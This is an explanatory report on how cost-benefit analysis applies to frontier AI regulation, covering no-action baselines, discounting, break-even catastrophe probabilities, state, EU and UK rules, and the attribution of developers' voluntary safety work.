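# Baselines, discount rates and catastrophic risk in the cost-benefit analysis of frontier AI rules

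## What regulators compare when they judge a rule for frontier AI

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to judge whether a proposed rule is worth having. Analysts estimate what society would gain and give up under the rule, compared with a forecast of the world without it, and express both in money as far as they can. Their estimates appear in a document called a regulatory impact analysis.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers often identify these models by the computing power used to train them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules for them since 2024, largely to prevent rare events that would cause very large losses. Cost-benefit analysis of these rules is difficult because there is no record from which to estimate the frequency of a disaster that has never happened. The result therefore depends heavily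 on what analysts think would happen without the rule, how much weight they give to future effects, and how they account for an unlikely catastrophe.

### The steps of an impact analysis

A cost-benefit analysis begins with the problem the rule is meant to solve. US federal agencies work from Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance, and under its 2003 text they should discuss the market failure that justifies a rule (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). Frontier AI has at least two possible market failures. A developer whose model helps someone attack a power grid would bear only part of the loss, so it has too little reason to prevent the attack. Developers also know far more about their models than the public does. New York's legislators relied on the second point in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.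 In the text published by the New York State Senate, they found that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers disclose too little.

Regulators also compare alternatives to a rule, and the two versions of New York's RAISE Act are an example of such alternatives. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. The law firm Cooley compared them in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The first version required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and barred them from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version drops both provisions and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of the original.

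An analyst would assess the costs and benefits of disclosure, audits and the deployment ban separately, because a package can pass a cost-benefit test even if one of its parts would fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that disclosure costs 10 million dollars and averts 50 million in harm, while audits add 40 million in costs and avert another 15 million in harm. Together they have a net benefit of 15 million, but the audits have a net cost of 25 million.

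Regulators measure a rule's costs and benefits against the no-action baseline, the forecast of what would happen without the rule. Only the difference counts as the rule's attributable effect. If the major developers would keep publishing safety frameworks anyway, a duty to publish them costs the developers little and averts little harm.

When a rule implements a statute, agencies must also choose whether the baseline includes that statute. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) note in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the 2023 revision of the guidance left room for both "with-statute" and "without-statute" baselines. If New York's regulator wrote a regulation that repeated the duties in the RAISE Act and required one new report, it would count only the effects of the new report under a with-statute baseline, but the effects of the whole regime under a without-statute baseline.

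Next, analysts assign monetary values to the effects. The benefits of a frontier AI rule are the harms it prevents. Its costs include paperwork, staff time, and the benefits of AI that the rule delays or blocks. If a testing requirement holds a model back for three months, the costs include the value of whatever that model would have done for patients or software firms in those months. Counting only compliance budgets understates a rule's costs, and crediting the rule with preventing every harm that AI might do overstates its benefits.

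Fines mostly cancel out in the totals because the state gains what the developer loses, which economists call a transfer. New York lawmakers have proposed a "RAISE Act 2.0" with fines of up to 3 million dollars a day, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* (2026). Those fines would change the totals only by changing how developers behave. For deaths, agencies use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Some effects cannot be priced, and the 2023 revision required agencies to summarise the important ones in a prominent place.

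Costs and benefits fall in different years, so analysts convert them into present value with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce future sums. At 3 percent, 100 dollars ten years from now counts as about 74 dollars today. The net present value of a rule is:

NPV = Σ (B_t − C_t) / (1 + r)^t, summed over the years t = 0 to T

B_t and C_t are the benefits and costs in year t, both relative to the baseline; r is the discount rate; and T is the last year of the analysis. A positive result means the estimated benefits exceed the estimated costs.

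In the last step, analysts account for uncertainty by varying their assumptions and reporting how much the result changes. For rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more, the 2003 guidance recommends a formal probability analysis.

### Who has to do one

In the United States, Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires a federal agency to assess the costs and benefits of a proposed rule and of reasonable alternatives if the rule's effect meets a threshold, originally 100 million dollars or more a year. The agency sends the assessment for review to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

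Circular A-4 sets out the method for that assessment. OMB first issued it in 2003, published a draft revision in April 2023 and completed the revision on 9 November 2023. Agencies had to apply the new text to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025. Febrizio and colleagues report that OMB rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text. Cordes dates the rescission to January, the month President Trump ordered it.

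The two texts differ in ways that strongly affect how catastrophes are valued. The revision lowered the default discount rate to 2 percent. It also let agencies count effects on the whole world in some cases. Under the 2003 text, agencies focus on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. Most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would probably live outside the United States, so this choice alone could change the estimated benefits several-fold. As a compromise, Cordes suggests showing the global figure as an upper bound, then scaling it down to what Americans would pay to protect people elsewhere. He was more critical of the revision's income weights, which count a dollar as worth more when it goes to a poorer person. He thinks they would combine efficiency and fairness in a single figure, and that politicians should weigh the two themselves.

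Other governments have similar duties. The European Commission prepares impact assessments for proposals with significant effects, and a Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks their quality. British departments assess significant regulatory measures, and the independent Regulatory Policy Committee reviews the assessments. In California, a state agency must prepare a standardised assessment for any regulation with an economic impact above 50 million dollars.

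Legislatures usually face no such requirement. Legislative staff may estimate a bill's effect on the government's budget, but that is much narrower than its effect on society. The three American state laws on frontier AI all came from legislatures, so no one had to show that their benefits exceeded their costs.

### The frontier AI rules in force or on the way

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The amended RAISE Act, which copies much of it, takes effect a year later. Both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars. Those developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes summaries of their risk assessments. About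 every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

Both laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than 1 billion dollars in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. New York's act does not count a fall in the value of shares towards the billion.

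Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, despite strong opposition from the Trump administration (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its law is very similar to the other two except for its audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The requirements for disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection start on 1 January 2027, and those for safety frameworks and audits start on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

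Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required all providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation, though free and open-source models are exempt from this second duty unless they pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Providers of models that pose this risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

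| | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No |
| Illinois | January 2027, in part | 72 hours | From January 2028 |
| European Union | August 2025 | Without undue delay | No |

Most of these duties produce information, which is hard to value in a cost-benefit analysis. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. A published framework prevents no harm by itself, so to estimate its benefit an analyst must also forecast what developers, customers and later lawmakers will do differently after reading it.

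New York is the most likely of the three states to publish a formal estimate. The RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services adopt regulations, including additional reporting duties. Cooley notes that California's law gives its agency no similar power. Under New York's administrative procedure law, agencies must ordinarily publish a regulatory impact statement covering needs, benefits, costs and alternatives when they propose a rule.

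In September 2026, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment. By mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). News coverage up to early December 2026 mentioned no proposed regulation under the act and no impact statement. Under the department's usual process, a regulation proposed in December could not be final when the act takes effect. For a recent lending rule, described in PYMNTS's *New York Seeks Public Comment on Proposed BNPL Regulations*, the department invited early comments on a draft, to be followed by publication in the State Register and a further 60 days of comment.

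Federal policy makes it hard to set a baseline for any future rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers think the three state laws already amount to a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere. If they are right, a federal rule that copied those laws would add only small costs and benefits. But the White House is urging Congress to override state AI laws, and the same firm warns in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the New York and California laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation. If the state laws no longer applied, the same federal rule would have much larger costs and benefits.

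### An illustrative rule and its break-even probability

In an invented example, a rule costs society 1 billion dollars a year, including all lost AI benefits. It addresses a single catastrophe that would cause a loss of 1 trillion dollars, and it cuts the yearly probability of that catastrophe by a fifth.

Let p be the yearly probability of the catastrophe without the rule. The rule lowers it to 0.8p, so the expected benefit each year is 0.2 × p × 1 trillion dollars. If p is 1 percent, the benefit is 2 billion dollars a year, 1 billion more than the rule costs. If p is 0.25 percent, the benefit is 500 million dollars a year, 500 million less than the rule costs.

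Between those values lies the break-even probability, the lowest baseline probability at which the benefits equal the costs. Writing C for the yearly cost, f for the fraction by which the rule cuts the probability, and L for the loss:

p* = C / (f × L) = 1 billion / (0.2 × 1 trillion) = 0.005, or 0.5 percent a year

That is one chance in 200 each year, or about 4.9 percent over a decade. The formula narrows the question from how likely the catastrophe is to whether its probability is above or below 0.5 percent a year, but it does not forecast that probability. The 2003 guidance allows agencies to use this kind of threshold calculation when they cannot quantify an important benefit.

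The formula also leaves out the discount rate, because in this example the costs and the expected benefits arrive in the same years. With p at 1 percent, ten years of the rule are worth about 8.5 billion dollars at a 3 percent rate and 7.0 billion at 7 percent, counting each year's net gain at the year's end. Here the rate changes only the size of the gain. It could turn the gain into a loss only if the costs and benefits came at different times, for example if developers paid now to prevent a disaster that could not happen for another 20 years.

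The break-even probability also depends heavily on the other inputs. Critics who think such rules slow useful technology would raise C. If delayed AI benefits add 4 billion dollars a year, the break-even probability rises to 2.5 percent. Those who fear worse disasters would instead raise L, and a loss of 10 trillion dollars lowers the probability to 0.05 percent. An incident that only just meets the property threshold in the California and New York laws causes a loss of 1 billion dollars. For incidents of that size the formula gives 5, which is a yearly count rather than a probability. The rule would then pay for itself only if five such incidents would happen every year without it.

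## The no-action baseline in official assessments of AI rules

The break-even formula uses the yearly probability of a catastrophe in a world without the rule. Nobody can observe that world once a government has adopted the rule, so analysts have to construct it, and there are several reasonable ways to do so.

### Four baselines for one rule

Analysts construct a baseline by deciding which laws apply in it and how people behave under them. An invented example shows how much these decisions matter. A legislature has passed a statute that will require ten large developers to assess the risks of their new models. The statute is vague, so an agency proposes a rule that spells out what a full assessment must contain. A full assessment costs a developer $10 million a year and averts $12 million in expected harm. Under the rule, all ten developers would carry one out, and the agency would spend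 $5 million a year checking them.

Before the legislature took up the statute, two developers did full assessments. Today four do, because two more have begun to prepare for it. Once the statute takes effect, six would do them even without the rule, while the other four would read the statute's vague wording narrowly. After the first year, one more developer would join each year because its customers and insurers ask for full assessments, so all ten would do them from the fifth year on.

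The table shows the rule's undiscounted effects over ten years against four baselines, in millions of dollars. The last column also subtracts the agency's $50 million.

| Baseline | Developers doing full assessments without the rule | Added cost to developers | Added harm averted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world before the statute | 2 | 800 | 960 | 110 |
| Today's practice, frozen | 4 | 600 | 720 | 70 |
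| The statute without the rule | 6 | 400 | 480 | 30 |
| A forecast of changing practice | 6, rising to 10 | 100 | 120 | −30 |

The rule passes the cost-benefit test against three baselines but fails it against the forecast. As the number of developers who would do the required work without the rule rises, the rule's costs to developers and its benefits both fall, but the agency's spending does not.

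A legislature that wants to judge the statute and the rule together should compare them with the world before the statute. An agency cannot undo the statute, so it learns more about its own choice if the baseline includes it. Today's practice is the easiest baseline to document, but it is accurate only if nothing would change without the rule, which is unlikely in AI. A forecast of what would happen without the rule comes closest to the definition of a no-action baseline, though it depends on guesses that the rule's opponents can dispute. Analysts can report results against more than one baseline.

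None of the four is a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a country has 100 serious AI incidents in the year before a rule and 150 three years later. Comparing the two years would suggest that the rule failed. But if people used AI far more by then, and the country would have had 250 incidents without the rule, the rule averted 100. A before-and-after comparison can also make a rule look more effective than it was, if incidents fell because developers' tools improved for other reasons.

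The no-action baseline includes all the harm that existing laws and voluntary measures would fail to prevent. If analysts leave that harm out, the rule has nothing to prevent and its estimated benefits are zero. The governments that have assessed AI rules did not deny the harm, but several left it out of their totals, which has the same effect on the final figure.

### The United Kingdom's "do nothing" option

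*Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), which the British government commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics, models possible AI rules. In its baseline, the UK adopts no new AI rules and leaves its other regulation much as it is, while other countries begin to regulate, starting with the EU's AI Act. The report compares this baseline with two scenarios for 2023 to 2032. In one, a new central regulator bans some systems and requires checks on high-risk systems before launch, much as in the EU's draft. In the other, existing regulators cover AI in their own sectors and firms assess their own systems.

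The baseline is mainly a forecast of revenue. Frontier Economics started from a government estimate, extrapolated from a survey, that British businesses spent 16.7 billion pounds on AI in 2020. It subtracted 40 percent for systems that businesses build for themselves and 22 percent of the rest for imports. That left 7.83 billion pounds in revenue for British AI firms, which it projected would reach 24.42 billion in 2032. It then estimated how much each scenario would add to or subtract from this revenue.

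Bans caused the largest loss, partly because the analysts assumed that a banned firm would have the average revenue for its size, while compliance costs would drive out only the firms with the lowest revenue. Greater consumer trust made up some of the loss, raising the intention to buy AI products by 0.38 percent under a central regulator and 0.81 percent under existing ones. The analysts derived those percentages from research on online shopping and warned that they might be too high. Overall, revenue fell less under existing regulators.

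Frontier Economics could not estimate how much harm either scenario would prevent and gave only examples of scale. By one estimate, workplace discrimination costs the UK 127 billion pounds, so if AI caused 1 percent of it and regulation prevented a tenth of that, the benefit would be about 100 million pounds. The analysts also left trade frictions out of the model, reasoning that both scenarios are compared with the same baseline. But frictions cancel out only if they are the same in the baseline and both scenarios. A British regulator with EU-style requirements would remove some of the baseline friction with the EU, and the totals omit this benefit.

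The *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, uses a "do nothing" baseline in which the EU passes the AI Act as drafted in April 2021 and the UK changes nothing. It looks ten years ahead, applies a discount rate of 3.5 percent, and gives its figures as present values in millions of pounds at 2019 prices.

| Option | Costs | Monetised benefits | Net present value |
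|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators, guided by voluntary principles | 203.4 | 35.9 | −167.6 |
| Existing regulators with a legal duty to consider the principles | 387.0 | 35.9 | −351.1 |
| A central regulator with new legal requirements | 7,566.7 | 56.7 | −7,510.1 |

Every option has a negative net present value because the only benefit given a monetary value is extra demand for AI from a more trusting public. Officials described avoided harm only in words, but expected the central regulator to prevent the most. They still preferred the legal duty for existing regulators, whose net present value is 183.5 million pounds lower than that of the voluntary version. That choice makes economic sense only if the duty's additional unmonetised benefits, chiefly avoided harm, are worth at least that much over the decade. The central regulator would need unmonetised benefits worth about 7.2 billion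 pounds more than the duty's to be the better choice.

Gibson and Tang (2025) think standard cost-benefit analysis suits AI rules poorly. Their paper, *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, includes this kind of break-even calculation among the methods that do suit them. The calculation would have shown ministers how much depended on the benefits that had not been given a monetary value.

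The baseline soon went out of date. EU legislators changed the 2021 draft considerably before adopting it, so the version in the British counterfactual never came into force. The UK government's later *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* assesses four options but gives no monetary figures, which it attributes to rapid change in the evidence and the international context. It still includes a "do nothing" option, but without figures readers cannot tell how much each alternative would add to it.

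### The EU's AI Act and the work firms do anyway

The European Commission's 2021 assessment of its draft AI Act used as its baseline a forecast of what would happen without an AI-specific law. The Commission expected the EU to continue revising its rules on machinery and product safety, industry to write more voluntary codes, and national governments to respond to public pressure with their own AI rules, which would split the single market. It forecast a market of 32 to 66 billion euros in 2025 but warned that public backlash could slow growth. One forecaster had predicted that the facial recognition market would grow 14.5 percent a year, but a few months later, in 2020, IBM stopped selling the technology after complaints of discrimination.

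The cost estimate depended on what firms would do in the no-action baseline. For one high-risk AI system, the Commission put the cost of the requirements on data, documentation and information at around 10,000 euros. It left out 10,733 euros for robustness and accuracy, because developers have to make their products work anyway. It then judged that firms would do about a third of the remaining work without the law, which reduced the added cost to between 6,000 and 7,000 euros.

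The Commission assumed that an average AI system costs 170,000 euros to develop and that complying with the rules would add roughly 4 to 5 percent. Applying that percentage to the highest forecast of AI investment in 2025, 65 billion euros, gave a total of about 3 billion. Because the Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of systems to count as high-risk, it estimated the cost for that year at between 100 and 500 million euros, plus around 100 million for outside checks.

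ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, put the cost at more than 30 billion euros by 2025, many times the Commission's figure. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), by the researchers behind the Commission's supporting cost study, disputed this estimate. The center had taken the study's figure of 17 percent, which was the added cost for a high-risk system whose maker meets none of the requirements already, and had apparently applied it to all AI investment between 2021 and 2025. If 10 percent of systems are high-risk, as CEPS assumed, the same calculation gives about 3 billion euros over the five years, before deducting work that firms already do. The Commission's total is lower still, partly because it covers a single year.

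A Commission spokesperson defended the deduction by saying that firms in competitive markets have to make their systems accurate and robust anyway. Benjamin Mueller, who wrote the 30 billion estimate, told Tech Monitor that this, if true, undermined the need for the law. The spokesperson replied that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on the goodwill of companies.

Mueller's objection would be decisive if firms did all the work without the law. The Commission assumed they would do about a third, so most of the work, and most of the possible benefit, would still come from the law. Mueller was right, though, that an analyst who deducts a third of the cost because firms would do the work anyway must also stop crediting the law with the protection that work provides.

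The cost to small firms also depends on whether they already have a quality management system. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that a firm with a turnover of 10 million euros and a 10 percent margin would lose 40 percent of its profits if it had to set one up. CEPS estimated that setup would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros and maintenance 71,400 euros a year, but only for firms without a system. Voss was therefore describing a firm that had no system, while the Commission was describing an average firm. The Commission's totals also leave out some categories of cost that its supporting study had included, as Haataja and Bryson (2021) point out in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act*.

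These figures are of little use for frontier AI. The Commission's draft dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and the Parliament and the Council added the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. A cost of 170,000 euros per system cannot represent a model that costs tens or hundreds of millions to train. An estimate for the added duties would have to start from the few developers affected and the testing and security work they already did.

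In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would, among other changes, postpone the act's duties for high-risk systems. The act was already law, so the baseline for the omnibus included it on its original timetable. Compliance costs that had counted against the act in 2021 now counted as savings from delaying it. By the 2021 estimates, a year's delay would save roughly 200 to 600 million euros, including the cost of outside checks, and would give up a year of whatever protection the duties provide. Both the savings and the lost protection are probably smaller in practice, because the technical standards that firms needed were late and many firms would therefore not have complied fully on the original date.

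### California's statute and its privacy rules

In California, the baseline determines how much of a large cost is attributed to the voters and how much to an agency. Voters amended the state's privacy act in November 2020, created the California Privacy Protection Agency and directed it to write regulations on 21 topics. The agency's proposal required some businesses to carry out cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, and gave consumers rights over automated decisions about them. It also updated older regulations and clarified when insurers must follow the act.

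Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, compared the proposal with a "business as usual" forecast of the state's economy for 2027 to 2036. They estimated that the proposal would cost businesses 3.5 billion dollars in its first year, when investment would be 31 billion dollars lower than forecast and employment 98,000 jobs lower. Later the economy would grow faster than in the baseline, as savings from reduced cybercrime overtook the costs. Reduced cybercrime was the main benefit they could value in dollars. They could not quantify the great majority of benefits, including those from stronger privacy rights.

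Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, sets out the costs of each part:

| Part of the proposal | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | 2.0 billion dollars | 308–615 million |
| Automated decisions | 835 million | 125–250 million |
| Updates to older regulations | 369 million | No estimate |
| Risk assessments | 207 million | 31–62 million |

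The economists aimed to count only what the proposal added to existing duties. They attributed the cost of the audits and risk assessments to the regulations and reported no separate cost for the clarification about insurers. Attributing the audits to the regulations is defensible because no business has to carry one out until the agency writes the regulation. But voters had told the agency to require both audits and risk assessments, so it could choose only their scope and detail. If an analyst attributed the whole cost of both to the statute, the regulations would account for about $1.2 billion of the first-year cost instead of $3.4 billion (the sum of the table's rounded figures).

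The fairest split of the cost between the statute and the agency lies between those figures because the agency had choices. Behnke and colleagues also assessed a weaker package that would cost 31 percent less and a stricter one that would cost 83 percent more. Business groups attributed more of the cost to the agency. CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency* argues that voters gave the agency only a narrow power over automated decisions and none over AI in general. On that view, the statute would account for little of the 835 million dollars.

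The estimates describe an earlier proposal, which the agency had narrowed by the time its board approved the regulations in July 2025, according to Metaverse Law's *CCPA Draft Regulations Sent for Final Approval* (2025). The regulations took effect in January 2026, and the duties on automated decisions start a year later. Opponents who cite the 3.5 billion dollars as the cost of California's current rules are therefore using an estimate for the earlier proposal, and arguably one measured against the wrong baseline.

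### Two measures from the US Commerce Department

In 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies with the most advanced models or largest computing clusters report to it every quarter. According to Rinehart, the bureau expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. The bureau did not convert the hours into dollars. At $56.40 an hour, the average wage that California's economists used for risk assessments, they would cost about $282,000 a year.

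Business groups called the estimate much too low. One executive put the cost at 570,000 to 815,500 dollars per company, or up to about 12 million dollars a year for all 15. Even that is small next to the illustrative rule's 1 billion dollars a year. But an analyst would also need to estimate what the government would do with the reports and what it would miss without them.

The proposal carried out an instruction in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, so an analyst would also have to decide whether to include that order in the baseline. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The baseline for an identical proposal today would include no such federal order, but it would include state laws that already require some reports.

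In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI diffusion rule, which required licences to export advanced AI chips to most of the world and to export the most capable closed models. The United States had restricted chip exports to China since 2022, so those restrictions belonged in the baseline. The effect attributable to the new rule came from extending controls to other countries.

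In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, just before companies had to comply with most of it. An analyst would find large savings from the rescission if the baseline assumed full compliance, but small savings if it reflected actual practice at the time, because few exporters had yet changed what they did. The more useful baseline is a forecast of what exporters would have done after May if the rule had stayed in place.

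### When a federal measure overrides state laws

The same reasoning applies to the White House's proposal that Congress override state AI laws. The baseline for that measure should include the California, New York and Illinois laws, with the duties that have yet to take effect. Measured against it, the money developers no longer spend on complying is a saving, and the protection the laws would have given is a cost.

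Suppose that the state laws together have the same cost and effect as the illustrative rule. Overriding them without a replacement would then reverse the sign of the rule's net benefit. If the yearly probability of the catastrophe would be 1 percent without the laws, it is 0.8 percent in the baseline, which includes them. The override would raise it to 1 percent, for a net loss of 1 billion dollars a year. If the probability without the laws were only 0.25 percent, the override would produce a net gain of 500 million dollars a year.

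The break-even probability without the state laws is still 0.5 percent. Because those laws are now in the baseline, the equivalent threshold for today's risk is 0.4 percent. An analyst who estimates today's risk at 0.45 percent and compares it with the 0.5 percent threshold would wrongly approve the override. Removing the laws would raise the risk to about 0.56 percent, and the extra expected loss of about 1.1 billion dollars would exceed the saving.

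Two mistakes would make the override look better than it is. If analysts leave the state laws out of the baseline, the override will appear to change nothing. If they include the laws but count only the compliance savings, every override will show a net benefit, however useful the laws were.

Supporters of the state laws may also mistakenly assume that an override would remove all the protection, when developers who sell in Europe would still have to follow the AI Act. Where developers would continue the same work anyway, the override changes neither its cost nor the protection it provides.

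Repealing a law also saves less than adopting it cost, because developers cannot recover what they have already spent. By its economists' estimates, California's privacy proposal would have cost about 3.4 billion dollars in its first year, while repealing it after that year would have saved about 0.5 to 0.9 billion a year.

A forecast baseline should also include state laws not yet passed. Supporters of an override expect many conflicting laws, which would cost developers more than the three similar laws adopted so far. If they are right, the override would save developers more, but analysts must also count the protection those future laws would have provided.

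Congress could also replace the state laws with a federal standard. An assessment would then count only the differences in cost and risk between the two. Suppose the standard costs developers 700 million dollars a year, 300 million less than the state laws, and cuts the probability of the catastrophe by 15 percent instead of 20. If the probability without any of these laws is 1 percent, expected losses rise by 500 million a year, so the standard leaves society 200 million a year worse off than the state laws would. If it is 0.5 percent, expected losses rise by only 250 million, and the standard produces a net gain of 50 million.

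## Safety measures that developers would take without the rule

The European Commission assumed that firms would do about a third of the AI Act's documentation and data work without the law. The share is probably larger for frontier AI, because most of the few companies that build the models already publish safety frameworks, test for dangerous capabilities before release and let some outsiders check the results. Economists call the task of separating a rule's effects from this existing work the attribution problem.

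### What developers already promise

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to red-team their models, with staff and outsiders attacking them to find weaknesses in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available. The law firm Slaughter and May objected in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies would test their models before release anyway, and that the pledge left open what the tests would involve and who would run them. As with a rule, it can therefore be hard to tell how much of the testing a pledge caused.

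On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up. Staff monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

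The accord creates no legal duties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path to self-regulation but thought it left questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions.

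Some outside evaluation has already begun. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR now have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot block the reports. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, under which it can remove confidential material and ask for delays in publication. A law requiring outside evaluation would add less at these two companies than at a developer that admits no outside evaluators.

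New voluntary measures continue to appear. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" for responsible development.

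### How voluntary work changes the break-even probability

The illustrative rule costs 1 billion dollars a year and cuts the probability of a 1 trillion dollar loss by a fifth. If developers would do nothing without the rule, it breaks even when the annual probability of the loss would otherwise be 0.5 percent. But developers might bear 60 percent of the cost anyway and secure 80 percent of the benefit, if they started with the most cost-effective measures.

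The rule now adds only 400 million dollars in costs. Developers' own work would cut the probability of the catastrophe by 16 percent and the rule would raise the cut to 20 percent, so the rule adds 4 percentage points. Writing a for the share of the cost that developers would bear anyway and b for the share of the benefit they would secure:

p* = (1 − a) × C / ((1 − b) × f × L) = 0.4 × 1 billion / (0.2 × 0.2 × 1 trillion) = 0.01, or 1 percent a year

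As in the override example, p* is the threshold for risk in a world with none of these measures. Voluntary work has already cut the risk by 16 percent, so the equivalent threshold for today's risk is 0.84 percent.

| What the analyst counts | Cost (million dollars a year) | Cut in probability | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voluntary work | 1,000 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Only what the rule adds | 400 | 4% | 1.0% |
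| Full costs, but only the added benefits | 1,000 | 4% | 2.5% |
| Only the added costs, but full benefits | 400 | 20% | 0.2% |

Each error favors one side of the debate. Opponents of a rule get a break-even probability of 2.5 percent when they cite developers' whole compliance budgets as its cost and also argue that developers already behave well. Supporters get 0.2 percent when they call the rule cheap because developers already do most of the work, yet credit it with all the protection. If the true probability without any measures is 0.7 percent, the rule has a net cost of 120 million dollars a year, but a regulator using the supporters' figure would approve it. If the true probability is 1.5 percent, the rule has a net benefit of 200 million dollars a year, but a regulator using the opponents' figure would reject it.

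The break-even probability does not change when the share of the cost that developers would bear without the rule equals the share of the benefit they would secure. If both shares are 60 percent, the rule's added cost and benefit each fall to 40 percent of the original figures, and the break-even probability stays at 0.5 percent. However, the rule's net gain at a probability of 1 percent falls from 1 billion dollars a year to 400 million.

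The share of safety work that developers would do anyway does not cancel out of the break-even calculation when the rule has costs that no developer would bear, such as the salaries of government inspectors. Suppose that inspection costs another 50 million dollars a year and that developers would do 95 percent of the work anyway. The rule then costs 100 million dollars a year and cuts the probability of catastrophe by only 1 percent of its level, so the break-even probability is 1 percent.

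Voluntary work could also lower the break-even probability. If developers spent 60 percent of the money on measures that secured only 30 percent of the benefit, such as polished public documents, it would fall to about 0.29 percent. Such spending is plausible for frontier AI because developers have the least reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits strangers.

### When several governments require the same thing

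Other jurisdictions' laws affect the calculation in the same way as voluntary safety work. Suppose three states adopt identical laws, developers comply with them everywhere, and together the laws have the cost and effect of the illustrative rule. At a probability of 1 percent, the true net gain is 1 billion dollars a year. If each state ignores the other two laws, each credits its own law with the whole billion. If each includes the other two in its baseline, each finds that its own law adds almost nothing, and any one state could repeal its law without harm. But if all three repealed their laws for that reason, society would lose the billion.

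A state considering repeal of its law should take the other laws as given, while a Congress considering whether to override all three should assess them together. The Illinois law mainly adds yearly audits, and the signatories of the White House accord have already said they will have outside auditors. The audit requirement would therefore make the most difference at large developers that did not sign and at signatories that do not keep their word.

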